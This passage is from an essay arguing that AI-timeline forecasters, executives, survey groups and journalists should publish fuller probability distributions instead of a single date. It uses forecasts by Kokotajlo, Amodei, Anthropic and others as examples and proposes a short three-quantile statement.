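Giving a range of probabilities has drawbacks, though. An official can act on a forecast of "16–29%" if the emergency plan is worthwhile above 10%, but can't tell whether to act if the threshold is 20%. The forecast is also harder to score, because if AI did arrive within two years, the score would be anywhere from −1.84 to −1.23. And readers can't always tell what a range means. The 35–65% that Lifland and colleagues gave in November could mean that the six authors had different exact probabilities, or that they shared a judgement none of them could narrow further.

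The objection doesn't justify publishing only a date. A median is as precise as any other point on the curve, and on its own it doesn't show how wide the distribution is.

### Readers who can't use a curve

After Ord published his essay, a reader asked him how to answer ordinary people who want to know when AI will transform the world. The reader said that explaining a distribution to most of his or her friends would take "an hour and a large napkin", and that people had found "between 2030 and 2040" uselessly vague. Ord said he didn't know the best answer, but suggested saying that leading forecasters can't rule out that it will happen before 2030 and think it will probably happen before 2040.

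This sentence is easy to say and gives people a sense of the spread, but "can't rule out" could mean 1%. On Kokotajlo's January curve, the chance of arrival before 2030 was almost 40%, so "it could easily happen before 2030" would be closer to what he believed.

Another reader proposed giving the 25% date, the median and the 75% date, because American students and their parents already understand the middle half of test scores at each university. The first reader thought three numbers would confuse more than 90% of people even more than two would. The temperature experiments suggest this is too pessimistic, at least for numbers in a sentence, but they didn't test dates decades apart. Either way, people's difficulty with curves is only a reason not to put the curve first, and forecasters can still provide it for those who can use it.

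### Stories, wide ranges and delay

A range of decades may also be too vague to make anyone act. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote *AI 2027* as a concrete story because they found claims about the future "often frustratingly vague". A government can rehearse its response to a model being stolen in a particular month more easily than its response to a probability distribution. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote Redwood Research's critique of Anthropic's forecast, thinks planning for short timelines has psychological benefits, partly because people can think about the near future more concretely.

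A story has to be specific about things nobody can predict. Lifland told AXRP that the team chose the broad developments that seemed most likely, but filled in many details they knew were individually improbable. He recalled giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals that the AIs in the story end up with. A scenario can be useful without getting such details right, just as a fire drill can be useful without predicting which room the fire will start in, but readers can mistake the date in a scenario's title for a forecast.

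Ord also worries that officials will use uncertainty as an excuse to wait until the experts agree. He thinks waiting would be a mistake because the uncertainty probably won't go away until AI is already transforming the world, and by then only crude responses will be possible.

A distribution can show how much waiting raises the risk of being unprepared. Suppose a government's preparations take three years. If it had started in January 2026, it would have been ready in January 2029, and Kokotajlo's curve gives a 28% chance that AI matching top experts would arrive before then. If it had waited two years for better evidence, it would have been ready in January 2031, and that chance would have been just over 50%. An official who sees only "2030" and whose preparations take two years might conclude that there is no need to start before 2028.

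The range alone, "2027 to after 2050", wouldn't have shown any of this. So a forecaster who worries about complacency has a reason to publish more of the curve and explain what it implies for decisions.

### Copied forecasts

Published numbers can also distort later forecasts. Suppose two people independently give AI a 20% and a 60% chance of arriving by 2030. A reader who averages their forecasts gets 40%. If the more sceptical forecaster sees the 60% forecast before publishing, and moves halfway towards it, they publish 40% instead of 20%. The reader's average rises to 50%, and the gap between the forecasts shrinks from 40 points to 20, although nobody has learned anything new about AI.

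In a reply to Ord's essay, Greenblatt gave roughly a 25% chance that AI would fully automate AI research and development within two and a half years, and 50% within five. He said he usually states probabilities close to what he would believe without deferring to other people, to avoid a cascade of forecasters deferring to one another. When he takes others' views into account, his distribution is a little wider and its median is later.

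His practice helps someone who is combining many forecasts, but it gives the wrong number to someone who wants his best guess. Forecasters could serve both by publishing two medians, or at least by saying which kind they are giving. Keeping the distribution private wouldn't do much to prevent copying, because a single year is easier to copy than a curve.

### When the date doesn't change the policy

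The leader of PauseAI US thinks timelines get far too much attention. In her view, the danger from AI has been too great and too close for at least two years, and the right response is to pause frontier development whether the worst risks are two years away or ten. She considers a strategy that changes with every new forecast too fragile to be worth pursuing.

Her conclusion follows if her premise is true. If one policy does at least as well as every alternative no matter when AI arrives, it has the highest expected value under any distribution, and refining the distribution can't change the decision. But people disagree about whether a pause is such a policy. Someone who thinks dangerous AI is forty years away may see a pause now as giving up useful technology for very little safety, and a campaigner has to argue about dates to persuade that person.

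One person replied to her that people do plan too much around a median year, and that planning around a distribution would make their choices more robust. They also thought careful forecasts had already helped convince people in governments who didn't share the campaigners' starting assumptions.

Mowshowitz takes a position between these. He argues that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows or if it fails when AI takes longer. To test a plan this way, people need a range of credible dates, but not the exact probability of each.

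### Does the duty depend on who is speaking?

Independent forecasters have the least excuse for withholding the distribution. Someone who has built a model already has one, and publishing it takes little effort. A person who answers a question about AI over dinner and has never worked out a distribution has less of a duty to give one, but can still add "but I'm very unsure".

Company executives may know about unreleased models, and they gain money or influence if people believe their dates. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is a useful case because he gave many versions of the same forecast in early 2025. The forecast was for "powerful AI", or "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields.

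In January 2025, Amodei wrote that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything was most likely to arrive in 2026 or 2027. In February, in a statement about the Paris AI summit, Anthropic wrote that powerful AI would arrive "possibly by 2026 or 2027 (and almost certainly no later than 2030)". In March, when Anthropic announced its recommendations for the US government's AI plan, it wrote "we expect" and gave the date as late 2026 or early 2027. But Anthropic (2025) used weaker language in the submission itself, writing that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as" late 2026 or 2027.

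The announcement attributed its forecast to Amodei's earlier essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. As Redwood Research pointed out, Amodei was more cautious in the essay. He wrote that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but could also take much longer.

The February version was the best of these because it gave an early date and a late one, with some indication of how likely each was, but none of the versions included a numerical probability. Redwood Research had to assume that Anthropic meant about 50% before it could discuss how to judge the forecast. Readers can't know which score to give Anthropic if powerful AI doesn't arrive by the stated date, because the logarithmic score would be −0.29 if the company meant 25%, −0.69 if it meant 50%, and −1.61 if it meant 80%.

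Amodei said more about his uncertainty a year later in Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He called 2026 or 2027 a "hunch" that could be off by a year or two, and put the chance of powerful AI within ten years at 90%, which he described as about as certain as one can be. That is hard to reconcile with his earlier "almost certainly no later than 2030". He may have become less sure or used the earlier words loosely.

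In the same interview, Amodei explained why Anthropic wasn't buying as much computing power as his hunch might justify. The company had to commit to data centres a year or two ahead. If it bought a trillion dollars' worth a year, expecting its revenue to keep growing tenfold annually, and that growth came just a year late, it would go bankrupt. So it bought enough to do well if progress was fast and to survive if it wasn't.

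Amodei was sensible to plan around the spread of possible dates. Governments need the same information because they also have to commit money before they know when AI will arrive. A company that protects itself against a one-year error in its forecast should tell the public that such an error is likely enough to plan for.

The date an AI executive forecasts also depends partly on the executive's own decisions. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that powerful AI was likely if the scaling laws, which link more computing power to better AI, held for another year or two. Three months later, he argued that slowing down to gain an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk (PBS News, *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time to catch up*, 2026). Forecasters in his position should therefore state what they assume about their company's plans.

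OpenAI has been clearer that its date is partly a target. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, described March 2028 as an internal goal for automated AI research and warned that the company might be quite wrong. Listeners still didn't know how likely OpenAI thought it was to meet that date.

A company that publishes a detailed curve could reveal what it knows about unreleased models, and a sudden revision could alert competitors to a breakthrough. These risks are a reason to publish three rounded dates instead of a full curve, but they don't justify publishing only a year.

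A survey organisation has no forecast of its own, so it should publish the exact questions, the answers and the method it used to combine them. It should also separate each respondent's uncertainty from the disagreement between respondents. This takes almost no work once it has removed the names.

Journalists can't print every distribution, and they didn't produce the forecast, but they should keep the words that give the date its meaning, such as "most likely year", "even chance" or "if nobody slows development". A link to the full forecast doesn't make up for a headline that drops those words. Forecasters know how headlines work, so they should write a sentence that journalists can copy without misleading readers.

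### A minimum statement

A short paragraph can include most of what readers need: the milestone, the conditions, three quantiles, the chance that the milestone never arrives, the date of the forecast and a link to the full curve. Here is how it might look for Kokotajlo's August 2026 forecast:

Kokotajlo forecasts when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. As of August 2026, he gives a 10% chance that this happens by January 2027, a 50% chance by November 2027 and a 90% chance by April 2030, assuming that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. He has not said how likely it is that this never happens. The full curve is online.

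The published forecast doesn't state the chance of "never". Readers have to work out for themselves that it can't be above 10%, because the forecaster gave a date by which he put the probability at 90%.

The date a forecast was made matters because the numbers become outdated quickly. Between January and August 2026, Kokotajlo's median for this milestone moved about two years earlier.

The paragraph has no chart to misread, and it can go next to a scenario without spoiling the story. Officials can see the early tail in it, and authors can see the late one. Outsiders can also score the forecast, because the three dates divide the future into four periods with probabilities of 10%, 40%, 40% and 10%. Forecasters who worry about copying could add whether they have taken other people's views into account. When there is room for only a few words, "an even chance by late 2027, if nobody slows down"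 would keep the two most important labels, the probability and the condition.

The critic of precise probabilities would probably object to "November 2027" and ask for a range of medians. Forecasters could partly meet this objection by rounding their dates or giving a range for each one, but ranges would leave readers with six dates to remember instead of three.

People who want forecasters to show the full curve first could object that three quantiles don't show its shape. The 40% probability between November 2027 and April 2030 might be spread evenly, or nearly all of it might fall in the first few months. Someone choosing when to finish a project would want to know which, and would have to follow the link to the full curve.

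Some campaigners would object that the late date weakens the warning. If a disaster is reasonably likely within two years, they may want the public to hear only about those two years. That could well get more attention, but it would reduce public trust if the two years passed without a disaster.

Others would reject forecasting AI timelines altogether. One long-standing critic has compared people who exchange timelines to people who exchange astrological signs, and might see a fuller forecast as a more respectable form of astrology. The leader of PauseAI US would presumably prefer that forecasters spent the time calling their representatives.

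Companies would probably resist publishing probabilities most. An executive who wrote "we expect" can later say it was only a hunch, but a published 80% is harder to explain away.
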